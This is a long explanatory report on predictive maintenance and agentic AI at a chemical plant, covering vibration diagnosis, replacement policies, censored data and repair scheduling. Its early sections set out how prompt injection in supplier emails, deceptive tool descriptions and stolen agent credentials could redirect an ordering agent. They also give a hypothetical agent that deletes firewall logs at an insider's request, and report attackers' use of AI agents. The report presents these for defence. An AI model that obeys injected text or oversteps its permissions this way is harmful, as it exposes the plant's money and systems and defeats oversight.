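Language-model agents are vulnerable to a kind of false input that does not affect fixed rules. The model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, and it can treat part of the material as an instruction. Security specialists call deliberate exploitation of this weakness prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six agencies from five countries, including ASD's ACSC, issued in May 2026, gives the example of a malicious email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download harmful software. The agent that orders bearings reads suppliers' emails, manuals and fitters' notes all day, many of them written by outsiders.

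Filters can remove some hostile text, but the agencies say only that input controls "can partially mitigate" the risk. They also recommend that agents take account of how trustworthy each source is. Neither measure is dependable enough to protect the plant's money from an unknown sender. It is safer to assume that some hostile text will get through and to split the work between two agents. The first reads the supplier's email and fills in a short form with part number, price and delivery date. The second can place orders, but it never sees the email and accepts only the form. An intruder may still get a false delivery date into the form, but the form has no free-text field that could carry instructions to the second agent.

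Tools pose the same problem because a model chooses among them by reading their descriptions. ASD's ACSC warns that models more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers may publish harmful tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones. The guidance recommends a list of approved tools and versions, with descriptions in a plain standard format.

Agents prove their identity with secret keys or tokens. These are easiest to steal when they never change, when several agents share them or when the organisation stores them carelessly. An intruder who steals one may not need to deceive the agent, because orders sent with it look like the agent's own. Detection software may also miss these orders, because its designers usually tune it to recognise the normal behaviour of trusted accounts.

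### The procurement agent and what an intruder inherits

The guidance describes a hypothetical case similar to the bearing order. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and communication with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop checking it. An intruder then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

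Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many to act for them. An insider can do this too. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an agent that installs software updates has wide access to company computers. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority to delete logs, but the agent's permissions allow it, so the agent applies the patch and deletes the logs.

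These are scenarios, and the guidance gives no figures for how often similar events happen. But its case for narrow permissions doesn't depend on frequency, because an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do through its own access, whether the cause is an intruder, a misleading email, a wrong catalogue price or a mistake by the model.

Suppose the plant's ordering agent may buy only catalogue parts from approved suppliers, for at most €1,000 per order. The agent could still place 500 orders of €990 in one night and spend €495,000. With a further limit of €5,000 a day, the loss after three unnoticed days is at most €15,000. The purchasing system has to enforce both limits, because if they exist only in the agent's written instructions, hostile text may override them along with the rest.

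### Identities, checks and one-way links

ASD's ACSC recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and that a registry list the agents a plant trusts, with their roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the list. Separate identities also make it easier to respond when a key is stolen. If the monitoring programs of all 1,000 pumps shared one key, cancelling it would stop the plant from monitoring any of them, so staff would hesitate. If each program has its own key, staff can cancel the stolen one and send a fitter to check that pump by hand.

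Each identity should have only the permissions its task requires, and no agent should be able to extend its own. The diagnostic software for P-417 needs to read vibration data and propose a work order, but not to pay anyone or change a pump's speed. Credentials should expire when the job is done. A contractor's program that needs the maintenance database for the repair on day 20 should have no access on day 21.

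The guidance recommends checking permissions at every call, because a permission that was right when granted may later be wrong. In one of its examples, an intruder compromises one of an agent's components, but the agent keeps relying on authorisations it received at start-up. When the ordering agent asks to buy a bearing, the purchasing system could check whether the agent is still on the register, whether there is an open work order for P-417, and whether the part, supplier and price fall within the limits. To deal with the confused deputy, it also has to check who started the request and whether that person or program would have been allowed to place the order directly. The work-order check also helps reveal orders that aren't tied to work on a pump, even if the logs look normal.

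The guidance recommends a central service that decides on each request, but it hardly discusses the risk that this service will fail. A bearing order can wait an hour for the service to recover, but control of a cooling pump can't, so the pump's local controller must be able to keep running within its hard limits during an outage.

The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. Several agents provide less protection if they run on the same language model and read the same email, because text that misleads one may well mislead the others. A second check is more useful if it works differently, such as a fixed rule that compares the price with last year's invoices. The agencies rightly insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

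Diagnosis and ordering need data from the pumps, but they don't require the business network to send anything into the plant. The plant can export the data through a data diode, a link with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. Because the hardware has no return path, an intruder who takes over the ordering agent cannot use that link to reach a controller. The plant also can't receive confirmation through the diode that its data arrived, so it may have to send important readings twice and number them so that gaps can be detected. Someone has to enter a revised load plan by hand, or the plant has to open a second, closely guarded route, which gives up some of the protection. The diode doesn't stop false readings from leaving the plant or protect against an infected laptop that a technician connects inside it.

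The May guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems, a stricter position than much of the industry's marketing takes. Drafting a work order for P-417 qualifies as low-risk and non-sensitive, and ordering a standard bearing within tight limits arguably does too.

### The attacks of late 2026

By the end of 2026, attackers were using agents too. CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports "numerous incidents" in which intruders used language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA gave no total, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI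 attacks on federal, state agencies*).

On 5 December the FBI warned that similar campaigns had targeted several infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Attackers had used one such tool, ARTEX, since August against sectors including energy and manufacturing, according to the bureau's list quoted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The warnings don't establish that the agents reached operational technology in any of these attacks, and breaching a manufacturer's office network does not by itself give attackers control of its pumps.

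Intruders have reached industrial controllers by more ordinary means. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a group that attacked water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain through controllers and other devices that their owners had connected to the internet. The group first defaced operators' screens and later manipulated safety controls. Unit 42 belongs to the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. But it did the research with Siemens, and the remedy the paper implies, taking controllers off the public internet, needs no special product.

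According to CISA, the attackers' agents use known techniques against known kinds of weakness, but they work faster and on more targets. The familiar defences therefore still apply: fewer systems exposed to the internet, prompt security updates, stronger log-ins and minimal permissions. But a plant has less time to fix a weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI found the agents link several small configuration errors until they gain administrator control. The agents may now find and use an excessive permission that once went unnoticed for years because no intruder had the patience to look for it.

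The FBI wants companies to replace permanent machine credentials and to keep human sign-off on payments. It also wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating systems, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. American agencies had already addressed agents that go wrong by themselves. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October three of them listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for such incidents and recovering from them.

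Automatic containment suits the business side of the chemical plant. If the software wrongly cancels the ordering agent's credentials, a bearing arrives a day late on an order that had eight days of slack. Isolating the supervisory control system is riskier, because operators would lose their view of 1,000 cooling pumps while someone may be tampering with them. The plant should automate that step only if the local controllers can keep the pumps running safely without the network and enough people are on site to read the gauges.

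## Deciding when a machine needs repair

Even if the reading of 5 mm/s from P-417 is genuine and comes from the right pump, the plant must decide whether the pump needs repair, and how soon. Engineers made such decisions long before they had vibration sensors, often by replacing each machine at a fixed age. Monitoring is worth its cost only if it leads to better decisions than these older methods did.

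### Replacement by age

Under age replacement, the plant replaces each pump when it reaches a chosen age *T* or when it fails, whichever comes first. A low *T* wastes working life and a high *T* allows more breakdowns. Let *R*(*t*) be the probability that a new pump survives to age *t*. The average cost per day is then

[planned cost × *R*(*T*) + failure cost × (1 − *R*(*T*))] ÷ ∫₀ᵀ *R*(*t*) d*t*.

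The part in brackets is the expected cost of ending one pump's service, and the integral is the expected length of that service. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) gives this formula and a condition that guarantees a single best age: the failure rate must keep rising as the machine ages, without levelling off.

Reliability engineers often describe lifetimes with a Weibull distribution, *R*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/scale)^shape]. Take a shape of 2, which makes the failure rate proportional to age, and a scale of 1,000 days, the age by which 63% of pumps would have failed. A planned replacement costs €5,000 and a failure €50,000. (These are higher than the earlier figures for a bearing because they cover a whole pump and a longer loss of production.)

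| Replacement age | Share of pumps that fail first | Cost per pump per day |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 2% | €40.3 |
| 250 days | 6% | €31.6 |
| 336 days | 11% | €30.3 |
| 450 days | 18% | €31.4 |
| 700 days | 39% | €37.3 |
| Never | 100% | €56.4 |

The best age to replace a pump is about 336 days, which costs little more than half as much as running every pump to failure. The cost barely changes between 250 and 450 days, so engineers don't need to know the lifetimes very precisely, but they do need to know that the failure rate rises with age. If the shape parameter is 1, an old pump is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one, and each planned replacement wastes €5,000. If it is below 1, as when most failures come from faulty installation, planned replacement makes breakdowns more frequent.

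Many companies use a cruder rule and replace all their machines together at regular intervals, so they have only one date to remember. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, 2026) compares the best fixed interval with a policy that considers every machine's age when choosing the date. The age-based policy cost up to 50% less in numerical experiments, but the calculation becomes unmanageable for a large fleet.

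Even when pumps are scheduled for replacement at the best age, 11% fail first. The average pump serves for 324 days, so the long-run failure rate is 0.107 ÷ 324 per day, or about 1% in any 30 days. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) derives the same expression for computers that are hard to reach. In the chemical plant, the 1% rate means about ten failures a month among 1,000 pumps, which monitoring might prevent.

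### From a vibration signal to a date

A vibration sensor produces far more data than a single figure such as 5 mm/s. *Agentic AI in Smart Manufacturing* (Fernández-Miguel, Ortíz-Marcos et al., 2025) studied an Italian tile factory where each sensor took 25,600 readings a second. Software first reduces these readings to a few features, such as the root mean square and the strength of the vibration at particular frequencies.

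The frequencies are useful because different faults repeat at different rates. If the pit is in the bearing's fixed outer ring, a ball strikes it this many times a second:

(number of balls ÷ 2) × (shaft turns per second) × (1 − ball diameter ÷ diameter of the circle the balls run on).

For a bearing whose balls press straight outwards, nine balls, 25 turns a second and a diameter ratio of 0.2 give 4.5 × 25 × 0.8 = 90 knocks a second. An unbalanced impeller would shake the same pump 25 times a second, once per turn. Early knocks are faint, so analysts often look for the regular bursts they cause in the high-pitched ringing of the housing.

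The software then calculates an anomaly score, which measures how far the pump is from normal. If healthy pumps of this type average 2 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.5, then P-417 is six standard deviations above average. The software must compare it with pumps running at a similar speed and load, or it will flag anomalies every hot afternoon. Fernández-Miguel and colleagues report that checking vibration alarms against temperature and load removed 89% of the false ones.

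A high score shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the fault. To identify it, the software compares the features with those of known faults. When two faults have similar early signs, a list of possible faults may be more useful than a single guess. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies a method called conformal prediction to railway equipment. Engineers set aside some cases with known faults and use them to calibrate how long the software's list must be to include the true fault 99% of the time. For P-417 the list might be "damaged bearing or loose mounting", and a fitter can check both in one visit. The 99% rate holds only if new cases resemble the ones set aside.

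Published accuracy figures for bearing diagnosis can be badly inflated. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) found that researchers often test a model on recordings from the same bearings used to train it. Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, which the model can memorise instead of learning the signs of a fault. When the test used only bearings excluded from training, one neural network identified about 64% of cases correctly on a widely used laboratory dataset. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier tested its software on machines that were not used to train it.

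The remaining useful life of 30 days for P-417 is only a central estimate. Suppose the 95% interval runs from 22 to 45 days, so that the repair on day 20 comes before the whole range. The extra load from the hot weather on day 5 moves the central estimate to day 24, still after the repair, but moves the lower bound to about day 18, before it. A planner who sees only the central estimate will leave the repair on day 20.

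*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) recommends removing a part when the lower bound of its predicted remaining useful life reaches the safety threshold. This rule makes sense only if the prediction intervals are well calibrated. In three test scenarios, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 97% of the time. They were wide early in a compressor's life and narrowed towards the end, which makes them more useful for deciding whether to remove a part the next day than for ordering a replacement that takes 12 days to arrive.

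There is roughly a 2.5% chance that a machine will fail before the lower bound of a 95% interval. Whether that is too high depends on the consequences of a breakdown and the cost of an early repair. In the first example with the bearing, waiting for the planned stoppage was cheaper as long as the chance of a breakdown stayed below 7.7%, so a 2.5% limit would bring many repairs forward for no financial benefit. Where a breakdown could injure someone, even 2.5% may be far too high. It is therefore better for the software to report the chance of failure by each date, as the survival models in *Predicting Survival Time of Ball Bearings in the Presence of Censoring* (2023) do, and let the plant set its own threshold.

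### One detector, two decisions

Suppose the plant adds monitoring to its age rule, and ten of its 1,000 pumps will fail within 30 days. The monitoring software catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound pumps. The planner gets nine true warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the warnings are correct.

Preventing a failure saves the plant €45,000, the difference in cost between a failure and a planned replacement. Preventing nine saves €405,000, if the fitters find each fault and replace the pump in time.

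| Automatic response to every warning | Cost of the responses | Failure costs avoided | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a fitter to inspect, at €500 | €29,000 | €405,000 | +€376,000 |
| Stop the pump at once, at €20,000 | €1,170,000 | €405,000 | −€765,000 |

The detector is accurate enough to send out fitters automatically, but not nearly accurate enough to stop pumps. Responding to every warning saves money only if the response costs less than about €6,900 per warning. To make automatic stops worthwhile, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.1% without missing more failures. It is easier to combine the two responses. If a fitter inspects every flagged pump and the plant stops only the nine that are failing, the total cost is about €209,000 and the net gain is €196,000.

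A supplier's 5% false-alarm rate also needs a time period. Here it means that the software wrongly flags 5% of sound pumps over 30 days. If it instead checked every pump daily and wrongly flagged 5% each time, the planner would get about 50 false alarms a day, or nearly 1,500 a month. Inspecting a month's false alarms would cost about €740,000, and even the cheap response would lose money.

A warning is more likely to be right when the pump is old. On the Weibull figures, a 300-day-old pump has a 1.9% chance of failing in the next 30 days, compared with 0.09% for a new one. With the same detector, about one warning in four is right for the old pump, compared with about one in 60 for the new one. A plant that installs sensors should therefore keep using its records of pump age.

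Accuracy, the most familiar measure of performance, is misleading here. The detector makes about 51 mistakes in 1,000, which makes it about 95% accurate, but software that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate and save nothing. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) instead measures performance by cost, with $25,000 for a missed failure and $500 for a false alarm. It puts the usual ratio between these costs at 20 to 100, so a plant that uses someone else's ratio may set its threshold much too high or too low.

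Error rates from small tests are also imprecise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025), a model missed one of 25 engines that needed immediate maintenance and wrongly flagged three that did not. The measured miss rate was 4%, but with so few engines, the true rate could be from almost zero to about 20%.

### Results from the field

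A warning system that does well in tests on past data may not reduce a plant's breakdowns. Staff may ignore the warnings, the parts may not arrive, or the repair may not help. Measuring the benefit requires comparing machines where staff acted on the warnings with similar machines where they did not.

The American military has tried predictive maintenance on some of its aircraft, ships and vehicles but has seldom made that comparison. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had examples of benefits but generally lacked metrics for evaluating them. The Defense Department issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but twenty years later the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

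Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a gearbox fault that might have led to failure within hours. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that replacing faulty components, including cracked bearings, had prevented 29 emergency landings by H-1 helicopters. Finding a gearbox about to fail is strong evidence that the warning was right, but it doesn't show how many other gearboxes mechanics opened unnecessarily or how many faults the sensors missed.

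The totals are harder to interpret. The Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding $215 million in costs on Blackhawk helicopters over six years, but its officials told GAO they lacked the data to show cause and effect. The Navy reported about 80% fewer "physiological episodes", in which problems such as lack of oxygen impair pilots, after it introduced a predictive tool for its F/A-18 fighters and related aircraft in 2019. Such episodes had risen from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017. After such a steep rise, some fall was likely even without the tool, and any other remedy from those years would also have contributed.

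Progress on measurement has been slow. In January 2026, GAO still listed six of its eight recommendations on setting metrics and monitoring results as open. The Navy had carried out the other two and now tracks measures such as unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour.

The study of the Italian tile factory looks more like an experiment. Fernández-Miguel and colleagues followed 20 machines for 12 months and recorded 146 failures. They report assigning machines at random to run with or without the new system and rotating the groups every month. But most of their results compare the new system with a three-month baseline of ordinary alarm limits, so a change of season or product could explain part of the improvement. The rotation is also a problem because a bearing that fitters replace in March after a warning will still be running well in April, when the machine may count as a control.

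The paper's best-known result is a 43% reduction, which the summary describes as a fall in unplanned downtime and the results section as a fall in emergency interventions. Elsewhere the paper puts the fall in emergency interventions at 34%. The savings are also hard to reconcile with the reported availability. The paper values avoided production losses at €19,400 a year, or 16 hours at its own rate of €1,200 an hour. Yet it reports that availability rose from 87.2% to 91.6%, which over 25,000 operating hours would be about 1,100 hours. Most of those hours may have had no value because another machine could do the work, but the paper does not make that argument. One author worked for a ceramics group.

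The false alarm rate, perhaps the most useful result for a planner, fell by 67%, from 23.7 to 7.8 a day. For 20 machines, that is still one false alarm per machine every two and a half days, and about 20 for every recorded failure. At the same rate, 1,000 pumps would produce 390 a day. The forecasts of remaining life for the main press bearings were off by 14% on average and reached at most ten days (240 hours) ahead, two days less than the supplier needs to deliver the bearing for P-417.

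Newer studies cover other equipment but don't settle the question. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) tested forecasts on real cars. Its main field result, an average error of 12.2 days, comes from six repairs for wear across four vehicles. An error that large would exceed the ten days between P-417's planned repair and its expected failure. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, used a much larger set of records from Scania trucks and achieved lower costs than earlier methods, but they calculated those costs from past data, and no workshop changed its practice.

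According to Plant Services' *Advanced IoT and AI solidify KONE's elevator and escalator predictive maintenance services* (2025), the lift maker KONE found 70% more faults proactively and had 40% fewer service disruptions with equipment in service. The drop in disruptions matters more to passengers, since the rise in faults found may partly reflect closer monitoring. Both figures come from KONE itself, however, and customers who pay for monitoring may also have newer lifts.

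*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) uses more than 4,000 maintenance contracts to estimate how preventive maintenance changes the number of failures and overhauls for a machine with given characteristics. This is more useful to a planner than a forecast of failure. If P-417 is shaking because of a half-closed valve, its risk of failure may be high, but a new bearing won't reduce it. However, nobody assigned the maintenance at random, so the estimate can be wrong if the records omit something that affected both maintenance and failures. For example, if technicians serviced some machines more often because the machines sounded faulty, but didn't record this, maintenance will look less effective than it was.

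The chemical plant could get a better answer by running a trial on its own pumps. If it acted on warnings for 500 randomly chosen pumps and kept the other 500 on the age rule alone, it would expect about 60 failures a year in the age-rule group. If monitoring prevented even half of the failures in the other group, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. With ten pumps in each group, the age-rule group would have about one failure a year, and the trial would show almost nothing about whether monitoring works.

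*Continuous time Markov chain model*, an Idaho National Laboratory study of a power plant's circulating-water pump and motor, concluded that predictive maintenance could improve the plant's finances but that owners should examine its cost carefully.

### The crack that no monitor detected

Some faults produce almost no signs that monitoring can detect. On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an Airbus EC 225 LP helicopter came off in flight near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) traced the accident to a gear in the main gearbox. As in P-417, the failure began with a tiny pit in a bearing, but this bearing was built into the gear.

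The helicopter had two systems that might have given a warning. One analysed vibration, and its data showed no rising trend or abnormal behaviour in any part it monitored. AIBN concluded that the vibration system's design could not detect this type of fracture. The other was a magnetic detector that collected metal particles from the oil. A damaged bearing normally sheds flakes, and the regulator certified the helicopter on the assumption that flakes would appear and staff would find them before the gear broke.

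In this case the crack grew beneath the surface and released little metal. The detector caught only 12% of particles from that part of the gearbox, and maintenance crews never found any particles on it during their checks. The crews had followed the procedures, and the detector was working as designed. The crack went from start to fracture in at most 260 flight hours.

A similar accident had happened off Scotland in 2009. A particle did appear on the detector about 36 flying hours before that accident, but because of a misunderstanding nobody opened the gearbox. Airbus and the European regulator responded with stricter inspections and a change to help particles reach the detector, and considered these measures adequate. Nobody fully examined how well the detector worked until after the second accident.

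The gears' apparently good service records were also misleading. Fewer than 10% of these gears reached their intended operating time, because overhaul staff rejected the rest for dents, corrosion or pitting. Airbus did not cut open any of the rejected gears, so it is still unknown whether some had the same hidden cracks. Investigators examined nearly 500 used gears and found dents or tiny pits on almost all of them. A pit could not have served as a warning, because rejecting every gear with one would have meant rejecting nearly every gear in the fleet.

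A lower alarm threshold would not have prevented the Turøy accident, because the vibration data contained no trend to detect. AIBN's *Report on the air accident near Turøy* (2018) recommends both better detection and a gearbox in which no internal failure can be catastrophic. The equivalent for a cooling pump is a spare that starts automatically. The plant needs a spare wherever a sudden failure would be dangerous, even if its monitoring works well on the faults it can detect.

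### How early repair removes the evidence

A model learns to recognize failure from machines that failed, and good maintenance makes those rare. The rejected gears are an extreme case of this problem. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes most industrial datasets as heavily censored, meaning that for many machines the record stops before any failure.

Under the 336-day rule, 89% of pumps leave service in working order. The other 11% fail earlier, at an average age of about 222 days. An analyst who averaged only those failures would estimate a pump's mean life at a quarter of the true 886 days. A plant that set its replacement age from that estimate would replace pumps too early, and its next set of records would include even fewer long lives.

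The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each machine as a survivor up to the day it left service. Suppose 100 pumps start together and one fails on day 100, so estimated survival falls to 99%. If the plant then removes 49 working pumps for other reasons and one of the remaining 50 fails on day 200, the estimate falls by a fiftieth, to 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97%. In Ganesaraman and Kulkarni's experiments, estimating lifetimes this way consistently led to cheaper schedules than learning directly from the costs of different intervals.

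However, the estimate only covers ages up to the oldest in the data. If the plant replaces every pump by day 336, it can work out what replacement at 250 days would have cost, but not replacement at 450. It has to let some pumps run longer to find out, preferably ones with a spare beside them.

Kaplan–Meier also assumes that the pumps removed were as likely to fail later as those that stayed. This is reasonable when the plant removes pumps at a fixed age, but not when it removes them because they are shaking. Most of the shaking pumps would soon have broken down, so treating them as average makes the fleet look more durable than it is. A manager might then conclude that monitoring is unnecessary, even though monitoring kept the failures down.

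Models that predict remaining life need complete histories even more. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, work out how many a model requires. In their theory, the information in a history depends on the square of the rate of wear, added up over time. If damage grows with the cube of age, as it roughly might in a cracking bearing, the first half of a life contains only (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, of the information. A plant that always repairs at the halfway point would need about 32 times as many histories. Few plants have close to that many, and one standard dataset of simulated jet engines has only 100 to 249 histories in each part.

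Le and Nguyen also show that knowledge of the physics can reduce the requirement by a factor of 10 to 100 for large neural networks, because the model no longer has to learn the shape of the wear curve from examples. This reduction depends on choosing the right curve, and a wrong one can make the forecasts worse.

A successful repair can mislead a model that is later retrained on the maintenance records. Suppose the software flags pump P-417 at a vibration reading of 5 mm/s, a fitter replaces the bearing, and the pump keeps running. If the database records only "5 mm/s" and "no failure in the next 60 days", the retrained model will treat 5 mm/s as harmless. After enough successful repairs, it may stop giving the warnings that prompted them. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) recommends modelling wear as a hidden state that each repair changes, so that machines that never failed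 still contribute data.

The model then needs evidence of how worn the parts were. The fitter can supply some of it by cutting open the old bearing, measuring any pitting and recording the result alongside the warning. This hour's work would show whether the alarm was true or false, which cannot be learned from how the pump runs afterwards. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) asked the European regulator to make helicopter manufacturers examine critical parts that fail inspection in a similar way. A plant should also examine some of the bearings it replaces only because of age, since any damage could reveal faults the software missed.

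## Turning a diagnosis into a scheduled repair

The diagnosis for P-417 is "damaged bearing, about 30 days left." Before a crew can open the machine, the plant has to settle seven matters, most of which have little to do with vibration.

| To settle | For P-417 | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A pitted bearing, or only a loose mounting? | Diagnostic software, then a fitter's inspection |
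| Task | Replace the bearing at the motor end and realign the shaft | Manual, past work orders |
| Parts | Bearing (12 days' delivery), seal, grease | Stock system |
| Skills | A fitter trained in shaft alignment | Crew roster |
| Isolation | Lock off the motor, close the valves on both sides, drain the pump | Plant drawings and an operator's check at the pump |
| Permit | Signed permission for a named crew and time | The person in charge of the area |
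| Production window | The stoppage on day 20 | Production plan |

These answers depend on one another. If the fitter finds a loose mounting, the plant doesn't need a new bearing. Nobody can sign the permit until the planner has named a crew and a time. Isolation keeps the pump from starting or filling while someone is working inside it. Software can draft the list of valves, but a person has to check the isolation at the pump, because the drawings may be out of date and a missed valve could kill someone.

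Past work orders should show what a task involves, but they are often hard to search. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) of IBM worked with records from 11 chillers, machines that produce cold water. Staff had described the jobs in free text full of jargon, without categories. Zhou and Patel used a language model to help draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the old orders with them. Their agent writes programs that count repairs, find jobs that one visit could cover and predict the next work order. The predictions were correct in 29.4% of cases for one chiller and 65.4% for another. They might help a planner decide which parts to check, but they are too unreliable for booking crews.

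### Three jobs and two crews

Suppose the stoppage on day 20 lasts eight hours and two crews are available throughout. Three pumps need work, and any job that does not fit must wait for the next stoppage on day 50. If P-417 has to wait, it will almost certainly break down before then.

| Job | Hours | Who can do it | Extra cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing on P-417 | 6 | Crew A | €13,000 |
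| Seal on P-102 | 5 | Either crew | €3,000 |
| Coupling on P-230 | 4 | Either crew | €1,000 |

Let *x*(*j*, *c*) be 1 if crew *c* does job *j* during the stoppage and 0 if it does not. If *w*(*j*) is the extra cost of waiting and *h*(*j*) the hours needed, the objective is to minimise the total cost of the postponed jobs:

Σ *w*(*j*) × [1 − *x*(*j*, A) − *x*(*j*, B)], summed over the three jobs.

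The constraints are:

- *x*(*j*, A) + *x*(*j*, B) ≤ 1 for each job, so that no two crews do the same job
- Σ *h*(*j*) × *x*(*j*, *c*) ≤ 8 for each crew, so that nobody works past the end of the stoppage
- *x*(bearing, B) = 0, because crew B cannot align shafts

The two crews cannot do all three jobs, even though the jobs take 15 hours in total and the crews have 16. Any two jobs together take at least nine hours, so each crew can do only one. The cheapest plan assigns the bearing to crew A and the seal to crew B and postpones the coupling, at a cost of €1,000.

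If each of 30 maintenance jobs can go to any of five crews or wait, there are 6³⁰ possible plans, or about 2 × 10²³. To avoid checking them one by one, an optimiser fixes a few assignments, calculates the lowest cost that any plan containing them could have, and discards all those plans if it has already found a cheaper one. A completed search proves that no permitted plan costs less than the best one found.

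Some optimisers can also show why a request is impossible, by finding a smallest set of constraints that conflict. If the planner insists on doing all three jobs on day 20, that set consists of this demand and the limits on the two crews' hours. It does not include the rule about shaft alignment, so training crew B would not help. Extending the stoppage by an hour would help, because crew B could then do both the seal and the coupling. The extension is therefore worth up to €1,000, but the optimiser has no data on whether the production manager would agree to it.

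### What a language model can add

A language model can read the production manager's email and write a schedule directly from a description of the jobs, but the schedule often breaks a rule. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 200 planning problems that the commercial optimiser Gurobi had already solved. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every constraint in 65% of them. It produced valid plans for 95% of the job-shop problems, which involve sequencing operations on machines, but for none of the crew-assignment problems, which combine working hours, qualifications and balanced workloads much as the pump repairs do. No model produced valid plans for more than 5% of the crew-assignment problems. The valid plans were usually good, averaging 89% to 96% of the optimal value.

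*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) later tested 13 models on 1,132 problems. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 55.9% of them, compared with an average of 15.2% across all the models. It solved nearly all the job-shop problems but only 4% of the hardest projects in which tasks compete for limited resources. Listing the same constraints in a different order also changed how many of them the models broke. A model should follow a rule against isolating two neighbouring pumps at once wherever the rule appears in the instructions.

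Both tests barred the models from using an optimiser, a restriction that a plant has no reason to impose. The tests also predate the models of autumn 2026, which may score higher. But even a model that always produced valid schedules would not provide proof, as an optimiser does, that no cheaper schedule exists.

Language models and optimisers work better together. In *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025), a language model turns operators' written policies into constraints and an optimiser does the calculation. At the chemical plant, "don't take two pumps off the north loop on the same day" would become a line of algebra like those above. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) gives some evidence for this approach. When the fairly small model Qwen3.5-27B wrote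 schedules directly, 23.7% were valid, and the median valid schedule scored almost five times worse than the best known. When it wrote a formal description of the problem instead, 55.3% were valid, and the median valid schedule matched the best known.

The form of the description matters, though. In the same experiment, asking the model for general-purpose optimiser code gave valid schedules in only 21.7% of cases. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) reports similar difficulty with delivery routes. Some systems that wrote optimiser code found valid routes for fewer than one in ten large problems within the time limit, while a language model trained for routing always found one.

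A planner may not notice a missing rule, because the code can still run without it. If the model drops the sentence about the north loop, the optimiser may schedule both pumps for the same day. The planner should see the full list of constraints in plain words before the optimiser runs. It also helps to feed in a few plans that each break one rule and confirm that the software rejects them.

### A supervisor or a fixed plan

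Before an agent can schedule a repair, it has to collect the readings, the repair history and the likely causes. Developers can organise this work in two main ways. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 141 tasks written with reliability engineers, using data from four chillers and two air handlers at a data centre. The records include 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years.

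Both designs use the same four specialist agents. They retrieve sensor data, match failure types to the sensors that would reveal them, run forecasts, and analyse work orders. In the first design, a supervising agent calls one specialist, reads the result, and decides which to call next. In the second, a planning agent writes all the steps in advance, a reviewer checks them, and the software carries them out.

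One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller had been switched off and its power readings were all zero, so the correct response is that there is not enough data. A supervisor can see the zeros before it requests a forecast, whereas a fixed plan already includes the forecasting step and will produce a meaningless number unless an earlier step checks the data.

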